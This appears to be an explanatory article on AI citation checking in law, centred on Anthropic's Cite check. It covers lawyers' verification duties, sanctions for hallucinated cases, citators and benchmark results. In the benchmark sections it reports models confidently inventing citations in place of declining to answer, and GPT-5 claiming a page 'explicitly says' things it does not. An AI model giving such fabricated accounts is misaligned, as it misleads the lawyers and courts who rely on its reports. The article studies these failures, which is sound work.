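The American Bar Association (ABA) applied these duties to AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets the model rules on which most states base their own. Under the opinion, a lawyer who relies on AI output without an appropriate degree of independent verification may breach the duty of competence. How much verification is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may need to do less with a tool made for legal work, particularly after good experience with it. But the lawyer must still review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors before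 submitting them to a court. A firm could reasonably cite the opinion to justify using Cite check for a first pass, but not to justify filing citations the tool had passed without a lawyer's review.

Some courts have written a duty to check citations into their filing rules. A 2026 amendment, quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Its docket number (SC2026-0673) indicates that it comes from the Florida Supreme Court. The wording plainly covers invented cases and wrong details. It is less clear whether it covers a correct citation to a case that does not support the argument, though Rule 11 and the duty of candour can still apply.

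The duty to verify does not depend on proof that anyone used AI. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes *State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026. A criminal appeal brief cited two cases that did not exist. The lawyer admitted not checking sufficiently but denied that AI had written that part. The court did not determine where the cases came from, but it removed them and the arguments built on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel.

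Several lawyers can be held responsible for errors in one brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a magistrate judge in a Delaware federal case found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. This late involvement seems to have reduced the local counsel's penalty, but the local counsel was still responsible for the filing.

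Penalties are often modest. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and set up clear procedures at the firm. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a case where a lawyer was fined $1,000 and given a three-hour course, but the judge still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite hallucinations because they were right on the merits, though their credibility is "in tatters".

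### Canada

Canadian courts and regulators also hold the lawyer responsible. Wilbur reports that in *Mazaheri v. Law Society of Ontario*, a disciplinary panel dealt with a lawyer's motion full of non-existent and misleading authorities from AI. The panel indicated that unverified reliance on tools such as xAI's chatbot Grok can affect who pays the costs and whether a lawyer is suspended while a case continues.

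In *Reddy v. Saroya*, an outside contractor had drafted a written argument containing invented citations. The Alberta Court of Appeal held that the lawyer who filed it "bears ultimate responsibility". The lawyer had banned AI tools at the firm but still needed to check the contractor's work.

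## How the citation check works and what it can miss

Anthropic says cite check looks for quotations that don't match, wrong page numbers and sources that don't support the claim. Each result links to a source, so a lawyer can check whether the flag is right.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how Claude makes the comparison, how often the result is right, or whether the tool looks for later decisions that undermine a case. It also doesn't list invented cases among the problems Cite check flags. Failing to find a source would be an obvious reason to flag a citation, but Anthropic doesn't specify what Cite check shows when this happens. Other companies have published more about their own citation checkers. Their methods are a reasonable guide to the tasks Cite check has to perform, but they don't show how Anthropic's tool performs them.

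### One citation, step by step

In an invented example, a brief argues that the judge has to throw out a claim because the claimant filed it late. The brief quotes page 12 of an earlier decision, *Hill v. Marsh*: "A court must dismiss a late claim." The judge in *Hill* actually wrote, on page 13: "A court may dismiss a late claim only if the delay harmed the defendant." This one citation has all three faults on Anthropic's list. Finding them takes six steps:

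| Step | In the example | Exact matching or judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the citation and the claim attached to it | Connect *Hill* to the sentence about late claims | Fixed patterns find the citation, but connecting it to a claim can take judgment |
| Identify the source | Match the name, volume and page to one decision | Mostly matching |
| Retrieve the text | Open the decision | Neither, if the source is available |
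| Compare the quotation | Notice "must" where the judge wrote "may" | Matching |
| Check the page | Find the sentence on page 13 instead of page 12 | Matching, if the copy shows the right page breaks |
| Judge whether the passage supports the claim | Notice that judges have a choice, and only if the delay did harm | Judgment |

Connecting a citation to its claim is harder than it looks in the table. Lawyers often put three citations after one sentence, each for a different part of it. They also write "*id.* at 14", which means page 14 of whatever source they cited last. If someone inserts another citation in between, "*id.*" refers to the wrong source. To notice this, a checker has to follow these references through the whole document.

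Connectors can help with several steps. According to Anthropic's directory page, *Descrybe Legal Engine*, Descrybe's connector can find cases, verify quotations, extract case references from pasted text, and retrieve passages. The page doesn't mention a feature for deciding whether a passage supports a claim, so Claude or the lawyer has to do that.

That decision requires some legal knowledge as well as careful reading. A quotation can be accurate and on the right page but come from a dissent, or from a passage where the judge sums up the losing side's argument. Descrybe also warns Claude users about cases from the wrong jurisdiction. Such a case may fully support the claim as a statement of another jurisdiction's law.

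### Exact matching and model judgment

*The LQ.AI Atlas*, the technical documentation for a program called LQ.AI, describes one method in detail. LQ.AI checks whether the quoted text matches the text at the stated position in the source, character for character. A looser comparison ignores differences in spacing, differences in quotation marks and common misreadings in scanned documents, and accepts a similarity score of at least 95 out of 100. Ordinary code does both comparisons and costs nothing to run. For paraphrases, a language model judges whether the source supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. LQ.AI can also ask several models about the same citation and either require them to agree or follow the majority.

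The tolerant comparison prevents false alarms over a stray space, but it can miss a real change, especially in a long quotation, where one altered word has less effect on the score. The short quotation from *Hill*, with "must" in place of "may", scores about 92 against the judge's words, so it fails. If the brief quoted the judge's whole sentence and changed only that word, the score would be about 97 and the quotation would pass.

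LQ.AI also gives each of the model's judgments a confidence score. The model rates its confidence as high, medium or low, and the program converts these ratings to fixed scores of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50, so a score of 0.90 doesn't mean that 90% of such judgments are correct.

Asking a model about every claim takes time and money, so some checkers do it selectively. Vaquill's *What Our Citation Verifier Actually Checks* explains that the company's program calls the model only for uncertain cases. The program skips claims that match the source almost word for word, and claims so far from the source that it has already flagged them. Among the rest, it always sends those with numbers to the model, because a wrong date, amount or section number is especially risky.

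Vaquill uses the model to catch errors like the two in *Hill*, where "may" becomes "must" and a condition disappears. But in the simplified code it published, the test for near-identical wording runs first. A long sentence with one altered word or digit could therefore pass that test and never reach the model, depending on how strict the test is. Vaquill's *Answer verification* also describes a separate check that direct quotations match the source word for word, which should catch the change if the brief puts the words in quotation marks. Vaquill is more likely to miss a close paraphrase without quotation marks.

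Clearbrief, a citation checker that works inside Microsoft Word, also uses a score for similarity of meaning. LawSites' *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025) describes how the tool flags citations with low scores, missing sources and formatting errors. A high score can be misleading, because two passages about late claims can be very close in subject and still reach opposite conclusions.

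In Cite check, Claude probably judges whether a source supports a claim, since a simple text comparison can't do that. It is less clear whether Claude also compares the quotations or ordinary code does. This matters because a language model reading two long passages can overlook a small difference, while code gives the same answer every time.

Anthropic already has two components that would suit the job. Its Citations feature for software developers divides source documents into chunks and has Claude point to the passages its answers are based on. Its deployment guide for legal teams describes subagents, helper agents that each do one narrow task, such as checking a citation, and report back. Giving each citation its own subagent would keep Claude from having to handle 40 decisions at once. The announcement of Cite check mentions neither component. A lawyer can partly test the quotation check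 by changing one word in a long, accurate quotation and seeing whether the tool flags it.

### How the sources limit the check

Cite check can show that a document agrees with the sources provided, but not that those sources are genuine. If someone uploaded fake decisions like the ones in *Mata v. Avianca* as sources, a brief's quotations could match them exactly. A connector to a case-law database gives better protection because the brief's author did not assemble the database.

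A case that the check can't find may still be real, however. The Free Law Project has a service for programmers that checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million in CourtListener and flags those it can't find, as Hicks explains. But the organisation is still scanning American case law to complete its collection, according to O'Diah (2026) in *AI Tools and Assistants such as Claude Can Now Connect to CourtListener's*, so a lawyer should look elsewhere before concluding that a case doesn't exist. The Free Law Project's public lookup page checks only the first citation in a pasted passage.

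A citation report should distinguish between citations that passed and citations the tool couldn't check. Suppose a brief cites 40 decisions and Claude can open 34 of them. If the report lists two problems and nothing else, a reader may assume that the other 38 citations are fine, even though Claude never opened six of them. Decisions behind a subscription are the most likely to be missed. A lawyer who cites an unpublished decision by its Westlaw number may need Westlaw access, or a copy from the firm's files, to have it checked.

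A decision's page numbers depend on which copy Claude reads. A copy from a court's website usually has the court's own page numbers, while a brief may cite the pages of a printed reporter. Unless the website copy also marks where the reporter's pages begin, Claude can find the quoted sentence but can't confirm the cited page.

Excerpts cause errors that are harder to notice. If a lawyer uploads only the pages that the brief cites, Claude can't see that the court rejected the quoted argument three pages later. Uploading the full decision gives Claude both passages, but it still has to connect them.

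Briefs also cite evidence, such as witness testimony and company emails. Clearbrief checks both legal and factual citations, and Anthropic's description of Cite check could cover both. Evidence may be easier to supply than legal sources because the firm normally has the whole record. It can be just as hard to judge, since a witness may say one thing on page 40 of a transcript and take it back on page 90.

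None of these checks can find an authority that the brief should cite but doesn't. If the brief leaves out the strongest case against its argument, every citation can pass and the judge can still get an incomplete account of the law.

### Source tags in the plugins

The plugins from May address citation errors earlier, by labelling citations as Claude writes them. According to Anthropic's *litigation-legal*, the page for the litigation plugin, Claude tags a citation it retrieves through a research connector with the name of the source. It tags a citation from its training or from a web search [verify] or [verify-pinpoint], and the lawyer should compare that citation with the original before relying on it. If the user hasn't connected a research tool, Claude tags every citation [verify] and adds a note at the top of the document that the sources are unverified. Lawve's *Regulatory Counsel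 Plugin* describes the same practice for Anthropic's regulatory plugin.

Three other markers show the lawyer what remains to be done:

- [CITE] stands where the draft still needs a legal authority.
- [VERIFY] marks a fact that nobody has yet confirmed.
- [SME VERIFY] marks a judgment call for a lawyer qualified in that field or jurisdiction.

Anthropic treats a draft with any of these markers as unfinished, "regardless of how polished it reads". This rule is sensible because readers can't tell from fluent writing whether a citation came from memory.

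The tags help most when a document has a mix of them. If Claude found 35 of 40 citations through CourtListener and recalled the other five from training, the lawyer knows which five to look up first. If all 40 have [verify] tags, the warning is accurate but doesn't help the lawyer set priorities.

It is also easy to read too much into a source tag. Anthropic contrasts "a verified citation" with one that the lawyer has to check, but the tag mainly shows where the citation came from. Claude could retrieve *Hill* through CourtListener, tag it correctly and still misstate it by writing "must" where the source has "may".

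The tags may not be completely reliable even as a record of where a citation came from. According to Anthropic's open-source guide, the plugins consist of plain text instructions and settings files, so accurate tagging probably depends at least partly on Claude following its instructions. A log of the documents each connector returned would be stronger evidence. The guide also names the research tools that the citation safeguards check for: CourtListener, Trellis, Descrybe and Solve Intelligence. Thomson Reuters isn't among them, so a firm that reaches Westlaw only through CoCounsel should test how the plugins label its citations.

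### Does grounding solve hallucination?

When Anthropic launched Claude for Legal in May, it used grounding to guard against invented cases. A grounded model answers from documents retrieved for the question instead of from what it learned in training. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Even as hallucinations show up in legal filings*, reported that Anthropic designed its connectors so that Claude could draw only on live, verified sources, such as Westlaw and CourtListener.

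A case that Claude retrieves from a court database exists, and the lawyer can open it. Claude also has less need to reconstruct quotations from memory when it has the text. O'Diah, writing for the Free Law Project, called an answer built on verified CourtListener data "categorically different" from one that relies on even the best model alone. The Free Law Project has an interest in that view because it runs CourtListener, but the argument is sound with respect to invented cases.

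Claude can cite unverified sources, so the claim that it can draw *only* on verified ones is too strong. The plugins work without a research connector, and even with one, Claude can cite a case from training or a web search, which is why Anthropic needs the [verify] tag. Anthropic's deployment guide gives citation hallucination as an example of a problem teams may find when they first try Claude on real work.

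Grounding also does less to prevent mistakes that Claude makes after it has found the right source. Fortune reported that a citation Claude formatted for Anthropic's own lawyers in 2025 had the correct link but the wrong title and authors. The incident shows that Claude can cite a real source incorrectly, but not how often a system with the full text of a decision would do so, because a link is weaker grounding.

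Eve, a legal AI company that builds on Claude, evaluates models with more than 24 measures. They include citation accuracy, case quotations with no basis in a source, and "memory leakage", which probably refers to material from training getting into an answer that should be based on documents. Lichtenberg quotes Eve's chief executive, Jay Madheswaran, as saying that Claude always wins the company's comparisons on the measures that matter for legal work. He gives no scores, so we can't tell from the ranking how often Claude still gets a citation wrong. Eve would have little reason to test for baseless quotations if retrieval had eliminated them, so they probably still occur.

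Thomson Reuters makes a similar promise for its rebuilt version of CoCounsel. According to *The Weekly Inference*, the law firm Steptoe's column on AI, the company says that every output rests on authoritative content from the first step of the reasoning, and that a lawyer can trace each citation to a linked source and read it. The links make checking faster, but someone still has to read the sources.

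### Good law and citators

Suppose the brief's author corrects all three faults in the *Hill* citation. The quotation, the page and the claim now match the decision. But a higher court reversed *Hill* two years after the judge wrote it. The reversal didn't change the text of the original decision, so the citation passes all six steps in the table. The reversal appears only in the later decision, which the user has no reason to upload because the brief doesn't cite it.

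A citator tracks later decisions that cite a case and labels how they treat it. A later court may follow the case, distinguish it (find that it doesn't apply because the facts differ), criticise it or overrule it. A case can also stop being good law on one point but remain good law on another, so a warning flag is a reason to read the later decision, but not always to drop the citation.

Anthropic's list of what Cite check flags doesn't include outdated authority. Claude could look for it through a connector, but the connectors offer quite different information:

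| Connector | Information about later treatment |
|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | KeyCite, through CoCounsel Legal |
| Descrybe | A case's treatment status and the decisions that cite it |
| CourtListener | The decisions that cite a case, but no citator yet |
| Midpage | Case-law research; the company has its own citator, but Anthropic's description of the connector doesn't mention it |
| Bloomberg Law | Anthropic lists the connector but doesn't specify whether it includes BCite, Bloomberg Law's citator |

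LawSites' *Two Legal Research Providers Launch MCP Integrations with Claude* (2026) compares Thomson Reuters' KeyCite with CourtListener. Thomson Reuters says KeyCite has 1.4 billion "validity signals". Users need a CoCounsel subscription to reach KeyCite from Claude, while CourtListener's basic connection is free to anyone with an account.

CourtListener's list of citing decisions is useful, but the reader still has to work out whether any of them affects the case's standing. If 500 later decisions cite a case, one may have overruled it while the other 499 cite it for something routine. Claude could read them all to look for problems, but the result would again depend on the model's judgment. The Free Law Project is building a free, open-source citator to check whether cases are still good law, and plans to connect it to Claude. Hicks reports that the organisation is testing the citator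 on a set of good and bad law built with more than 80 volunteer legal experts.

The connectors in Anthropic's May announcement did not include LexisNexis, which owns Shepard's, the other long-established citator, so a firm that relies on Shepard's may have to run that check separately.

Established citators make mistakes too. Ambrogi (2026), in *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite*, describes a 2018 study by Paul Hellyer, a law librarian at William & Mary. Hellyer examined 357 pairs of decisions where at least one of Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite had labelled the later decision's treatment of the earlier one as negative. All three agreed on a negative label in only 53 pairs, or 15%. Hellyer counted missing labels, wrongly positive or neutral labels and inaccurate negative labels as failures, and found failure rates of 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite.

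These figures cover only relationships that at least one citator had labelled negative, so they don't mean that a third of all KeyCite or Shepard's results are wrong. The sample excluded the many routine citations that are easy to label, and it couldn't include negative treatment that all three citators had missed. The companies may also have improved their products since 2018. Even so, the disagreement is large enough that a clean result from one citator shouldn't settle the status of a case that the whole argument depends on.

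John Rizner, who led the development of a rival citator at the legal software company Filevine, compared Westlaw and Lexis on one decision, *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*. He found 28 reported opinions with negative treatment on Westlaw and 13 on Lexis, with an overlap of about 41%. That is consistent with 12 shared opinions out of 29 in total, which would leave 16 found only on Westlaw and one found only on Lexis. A single case chosen by a competitor is weak evidence of which service is better overall.

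Filevine's citator lets a lawyer highlight a passage and check whether later courts have undercut the rule in it. This helps when they have undercut only one point in a decision, because a flag on the whole case can't show which part is affected. Filevine also released a tool that checks briefs for invented citations, altered quotations and misdescribed cases. Its chief executive says the citator performs at least as well as the leading ones, but Ambrogi cites no independent test of that claim.

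Legora, a Swedish company whose legal AI platform uses Claude, also plans to build its own citator. Law360's *Legora Plans 'Full Ontology Of Law And AI-Native Citator'* reports that the company is hiring a team of attorney-editors as part of an effort to cite case law more accurately. The ontology in the title is a structured map of legal concepts and their connections. Legora had already bought Qura, a legal research company, in April 2026, according to ABA Journal's *Legal tech company Legora acquires AI-native legal research platform Qura*.

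Legora has decided to hire lawyers for its planned citator, even though it calls the product "AI-native". A model can sort large numbers of citing decisions quickly, but courts often limit an earlier case without using the word "overrule", and an editor can review those less obvious labels. Cite check could use the citator's data if Legora's connector to Claude eventually carries it.

### A brief with 40 citations

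Some invented figures show how much a good but imperfect checker would leave for the lawyer. A brief has 40 citations, and four are faulty. The tool catches 90% of faulty citations and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. On average, over many such briefs, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Sound | 1.8 | 34.2 | 36 |
| Total | 5.4 | 34.6 | 40 |

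The tool's recall, the share of real faults it finds, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 3.6 divided by 5.4, or about two-thirds. The lawyer would have five or six flagged citations to examine in a typical brief.

An average of 0.4 missed faults still matters because a single fault can be enough to get a lawyer into trouble. If the tool's misses are independent of one another, the chance that it catches all four faults is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A lawyer who read only the flagged citations would then file about 34% of such briefs with at least one error still in them.

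Misses may not be independent in practice. If all four faults came from the same misunderstanding, the tool might catch all of them or none. If it always did so, the chance of a remaining fault would fall to 10%, but any brief with a remaining fault would contain all four. If the tool never missed more than one fault per brief, the chance would rise to 40%.

How often a flag is right also depends on how many faulty citations the draft has. If only one of the 40 were faulty, the same tool would catch 0.9 faults on average and wrongly flag 1.95 sound citations, so fewer than a third of its flags would be right. A careful team would therefore see mostly false alarms and might start to dismiss flags without opening the source.

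Running the same check twice could catch more faults. If the second run's misses were independent of the first's, only 1% of faults would escape both, and the chance that any remained would fall to about 4%, though the average number of sound citations falsely flagged would nearly double, from 1.8 to about 3.5. But a model that misread a passage once is quite likely to misread it the same way again, so the real gain would probably be smaller. It makes more sense to combine checks that fail for different reasons: exact text matching for quotations, a citator for later history, and a lawyer who reads the source to see whether it supports the claim. A lawyer who doesn't have time to read all 34 or 35 unflagged citations with equal care can start with the ones the argument depends on most.

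## What tests show about AI accuracy on legal citations

Neither Anthropic nor anyone else appears to have published an error rate for Cite check. Anthropic says on its product page that it tests Claude on citation accuracy, but gives no results. The best available evidence comes from tests of similar systems. In the closest match, a Princeton experiment reported in *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), Claude found 63% of the errors planted in excerpts from legal documents.

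Many tests of legal AI ask a system a legal question and grade its answer, including the sources it cites. A system that does well on these tests can still overlook a misquotation in someone else's brief, because checking citations is a different skill. The tests are useful for judging Cite check mainly because they show how AI misreads real cases.

### The Stanford study of 2024

In early 2024 the large legal publishers were advertising grounding as a cure for hallucination. A Thomson Reuters executive said it reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in Westlaw's AI research tool. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* with 202 questions, which they registered publicly in advance so they couldn't be accused of picking ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general legal research questions, and 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a change in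 the law. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption that the tool should correct.

The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted an answer as incomplete if it was a refusal or was correct but cited no source. Three people graded the answers by hand. A fourth graded a sample of 48 answers without seeing the earlier grades and agreed with them on 85%.

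| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no legal database to consult. The 17% rate for Ask Practical Law AI is misleadingly low because the tool rarely gave a complete answer. Excluding its incomplete answers, almost half were hallucinated. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

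Many of the errors involved real cases, so a lookup that only confirmed the cases existed would not have caught them. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's actual holding in *Robers v. United States*. In another answer, it treated a company's announcement as the court's ruling. It also reported that a Nebraska court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

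Westlaw's tool also sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspected that the system was hiding citations flagged by KeyCite but keeping the sentences based on them. A citation checker would have nothing to check in such a sentence.

The vendors used narrower definitions of hallucination. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues found this true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. When LexisNexis released a new version after the tests, it said "our promise is not perfection" and repeated the promise about links. The narrower definition is reasonable for describing invented cases, but it leaves out most of what a lawyer needs to check.

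Thomson Reuters refused three requests to test Westlaw's tool, so the first version of the study included only one of the company's products, Ask Practical Law AI. That tool searches practice guides instead of case law, which made it a poor stand-in for a case-law research tool. Thomson Reuters granted access to the Westlaw tool after those results came out. It was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

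These rates are out of date. The researchers collected the answers between March and May 2024, when Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4. Thomson Reuters has since rebuilt CoCounsel with Anthropic's toolkit. A later version of the study, *Hallucination-Free* (2025), repeats the main findings, so people may cite the 2024 results as if they were from 2025.

### AI products against lawyers

Unlike the Stanford study, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared AI with human lawyers. Law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith helped Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, assemble 200 questions about US law, with reference answers. In July 2025 Vals put the questions to ChatGPT and three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions and could use any resource except generative AI.

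At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers who wrote answers scored 69%.

ChatGPT matched the legal products' average accuracy of 80%. The legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT for their sources, which suggests that a specialised database helps more with citing the law than with answering correctly.

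The lawyers' score probably understates their ability somewhat, because they wrote shorter answers and may have lost marks for leaving out points in the reference answers. They did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question, particularly those that required context and judgment.

The choice of products is a bigger problem. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the market leaders were missing. Harvey and Thomson Reuters had taken part in Vals' first report that February, which covered other tasks such as summarising documents, according to LawSites' *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that Vals let vendors withdraw before publication, and that at least one major vendor took the research test but kept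 its results private. The published scores may therefore overstate how well the tested products did as a group. At least one participant is also a Vals customer, though blind grading makes favouritism less likely.

The study provides little direct evidence about Cite check. Claude was not one of the products tested, and Vals did not test whether a system could find sources for a particular argument or produce citations in a required format.

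### What Claude's 90.9% measures

Anthropic published its best-known legal score, 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 on BigLaw Bench, with the May 2026 launch. The figure comes from Winston Weinberg, the chief executive of Harvey, a business partner that created the benchmark and sells products built on Claude.

BigLaw Bench consists of tasks based on the work that large law firms bill for, such as drafting and analysing documents. Harvey scores each answer against a list of what a good answer should contain and takes off points for mistakes. The score is roughly the share of a lawyer-quality piece of work that the model completes.

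The 90.9% score covers general legal work, so it can't show how often Claude cites real cases or quotes them accurately. Suppose Claude earns 18 of 20 points on a research memo because it covers the right issues but invents one of its five cases. The memo scores 90%, but only 80% of its citations are real. A contract task may not involve any case citations. The benchmark can help compare models on general legal work, and Weinberg said 90.9% was the highest score of any Claude model at the time.

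Anthropic's product page still displays this score, though it also features a newer model, Claude Fable 5. A customer quoted there says that in blind review, Fable 5's redlines (suggested changes to a contract) always matched or beat those of the model the customer was using. The customer gives no sample size, and redlining a contract requires different skills from checking a citation. Opus 4.8, tested in the Princeton experiment, seems to be the newest Claude model with a detailed public score for finding citation errors. Cite check may well do better with a stronger model, but nobody has published a measurement of this.

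### Writing citations and checking them

Writing a citation from memory is very hard for a language model because it has to recall the exact volume and page. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models without search tools, using about 24,000 questions based on 1,000 US court opinions. When the models had to name the cases a court had relied on, the best one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. Nearly all the models answered these questions with confident but unreliable citations instead of declining to answer.

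The test was deliberately severe. A model got no credit for a relevant case that the court hadn't cited, and a lawyer without a database would also score close to zero. The results are a good reason not to rely on a model's memory for citations, but the test didn't measure how Claude performs with access to CourtListener.

The same models scored between 40 and 96 when judging citations or cases they were given. Checking seems easier than recall, but these scores are hard to interpret. One very small model scored 0.06 on recalling citations and 91 on verifying cases, about 20 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model with almost no knowledge of case law shouldn't be that good at verifying it, so its score probably reflects something else, such as a habit of answering in a certain way. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers.

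In a more realistic test of citations in ordinary drafting, Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight ChatGPT models released between late 2023 and late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 citations against CourtListener and Westlaw. Early models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These rates include only citations that didn't exist or had the wrong case name, so counting real cases that didn't support the argument would raise them.

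The researchers chose models that free ChatGPT users got by default. The results are therefore most relevant to people without a lawyer, and they don't cover the stronger models of 2026. But they show that a newer model can be worse at citations than an older one.

### The closest test to Cite check

For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues collected federal appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT to write them. They took 1,000 excerpts and planted errors in half of them. They also added 300 short AI-written descriptions of court decisions, most of them inaccurate. They tested several AI systems on 390 of these 1,300 texts and automatically compared the errors each system flagged with the known errors.

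One of the systems was Claude Code running Opus 4.8, with web search and a connector to CourtListener. This setup is probably quite similar to Cite check with the same connector, although Anthropic may have given Cite check better instructions. The researchers ran GPT-5 with similar search tools in their own program.

| | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Found: citations that don't exist | 93.5% | 100% |
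| Found: wrong case names | 83.8% | 100% |
| Found: altered quotations | 71.7% | 95.2% |
| Found: claims the case doesn't support | 66.4% | 83.2% |
| Found: wrong page numbers | 3.6% | 52.8% |
| All errors found (recall) | 62.8% | 84.4% |
| Flags that were correct (precision) | 76.1% | 40.8% |

GPT-5 found more errors of every kind than Claude, but about six in ten of its flags were wrong, compared with about one in four of Claude's. A lawyer who plans to read every source anyway might prefer GPT-5's longer list, while one with only an hour might prefer Claude's, even though it misses more than a third of the errors. At that rate, Claude would catch all four errors in the previous section's hypothetical 40-citation brief only about 16% of the time, if its misses were independent.

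The results for nonexistent citations may overstate accuracy, because the researchers created these citations with law reports that don't exist, such as a fourth series of the California Reporter. Invented citations in real filings can look much more convincing. *Varghese*, the fake case from *Mata v. Avianca*, used the volume and page of a different case, so it more closely resembles the wrong case names in the table, and Claude missed about one in six of those.

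The researchers altered quotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms, such as changing "falls within" to "resides within." Claude missed 28% of these changes. Cite check could do much better if it uses ordinary code to compare quotations with their sources.

Claude's 3.6% for wrong pages looks odd because the published margin of error, 14 points, would put the lower end below zero. But a figure close to zero fits Claude's overall recall, so it is unlikely to be a simple misprint. The figure for GPT-5 is also uncertain. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson about the same research, puts it at 18.2%. Every system did badly on page numbers, which Anthropic says Cite check covers.

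Claude was much less likely than Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 to flag a correct citation as an error when CourtListener's lookup didn't recognise it. The test included 132 such citations. Gemini flagged 66% of them, GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude flagged about 11%. When the lookup failed, Claude often searched for the decision itself. This is sensible, but it can confirm that a case exists without confirming that the citation has the right Westlaw number.

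A real brief would be harder to check than the test excerpts because it can have far more citations. The excerpts had a median of two, and GPT-5 still ran out of its allotted 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts. The longest brief in the collection cites more than 1,000 authorities. But access to decisions would be easier, because a law firm can give Cite check the full text from its own subscriptions. The tested systems depended on free sources, and about 20% of the opinions they retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

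Precision would also be lower in practice, because about a quarter of the citations in the full collection were faulty, a much higher share than in a carefully prepared brief.

GPT-5 also found more than ten mistakes that nobody had planted. One filed brief, for example, cited volume 216 of a law report instead of volume 276. This is modest evidence that a checker can help even careful lawyers. The researchers have published their data and code, so Anthropic or anyone else could run Cite check on the same excerpts.

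### When the model has the right page

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results on page numbers mainly to missing information, since free copies of decisions often lack the printed page breaks. Better sources would help, but probably wouldn't be enough. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the claim, and the models still missed many errors.

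Verma, a researcher at Bloomberg, tested 14 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs. In some citations, he replaced the case with an unrelated one. In others, he replaced it with another case from the same document or changed only the page.

All the models caught at least 93% of the unrelated cases. They caught between 37% and 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and between 52% and 83% in briefs. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest wrong pages in opinions, 36.5%, and the second fewest in briefs, 54%. It also had the fewest false alarms, flagging about 4% of the sound citations in opinions and 5% in briefs. The older Claude Sonnet 4 caught more wrong pages than Opus 4.6 but raised many more false alarms. A generally stronger model may flag citations less readily, so a model upgrade won't necessarily make a checker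 more thorough.

Instructions made a large difference. Verma told the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a passage just because it was on the same topic. Opus 4.6 then caught 51.5% of wrong pages in opinions and 77.3% in briefs, while its false alarms rose by less than two percentage points. False alarms rose much more for some other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from flagging 12% of sound citations to more than 36%. Anthropic's instructions for Cite check could therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

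In one example, a court had quoted an earlier decision about the need to read statements in context, and Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371. Page 371 is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something about context. In about two-thirds of the errors Verma examined, GPT-5 similarly described words that weren't on the page.

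A text search would catch many of these errors without a language model. When GPT-5 missed a wrong page and the claim contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time.

Verma's figures may slightly understate what the models can do, because a changed page sometimes still supports the claim and the test counts a model as wrong for accepting it. Three legal analysts checked a small sample and agreed with the test's labels 84% to 88% of the time. Bloomberg also sells legal research tools, but the study doesn't rate any of its products and both collections of citations are public.

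### Do lawyers check better with AI?

None of these tests had lawyers check citations with an AI tool. Vals compared lawyers who couldn't use AI with AI products working without a lawyer. Verma says his study doesn't cover lawyers reviewing a model's work. He cites earlier research suggesting that AI can make lawyers more productive when they use it judiciously and under supervision, but being more productive doesn't necessarily mean they catch more errors.

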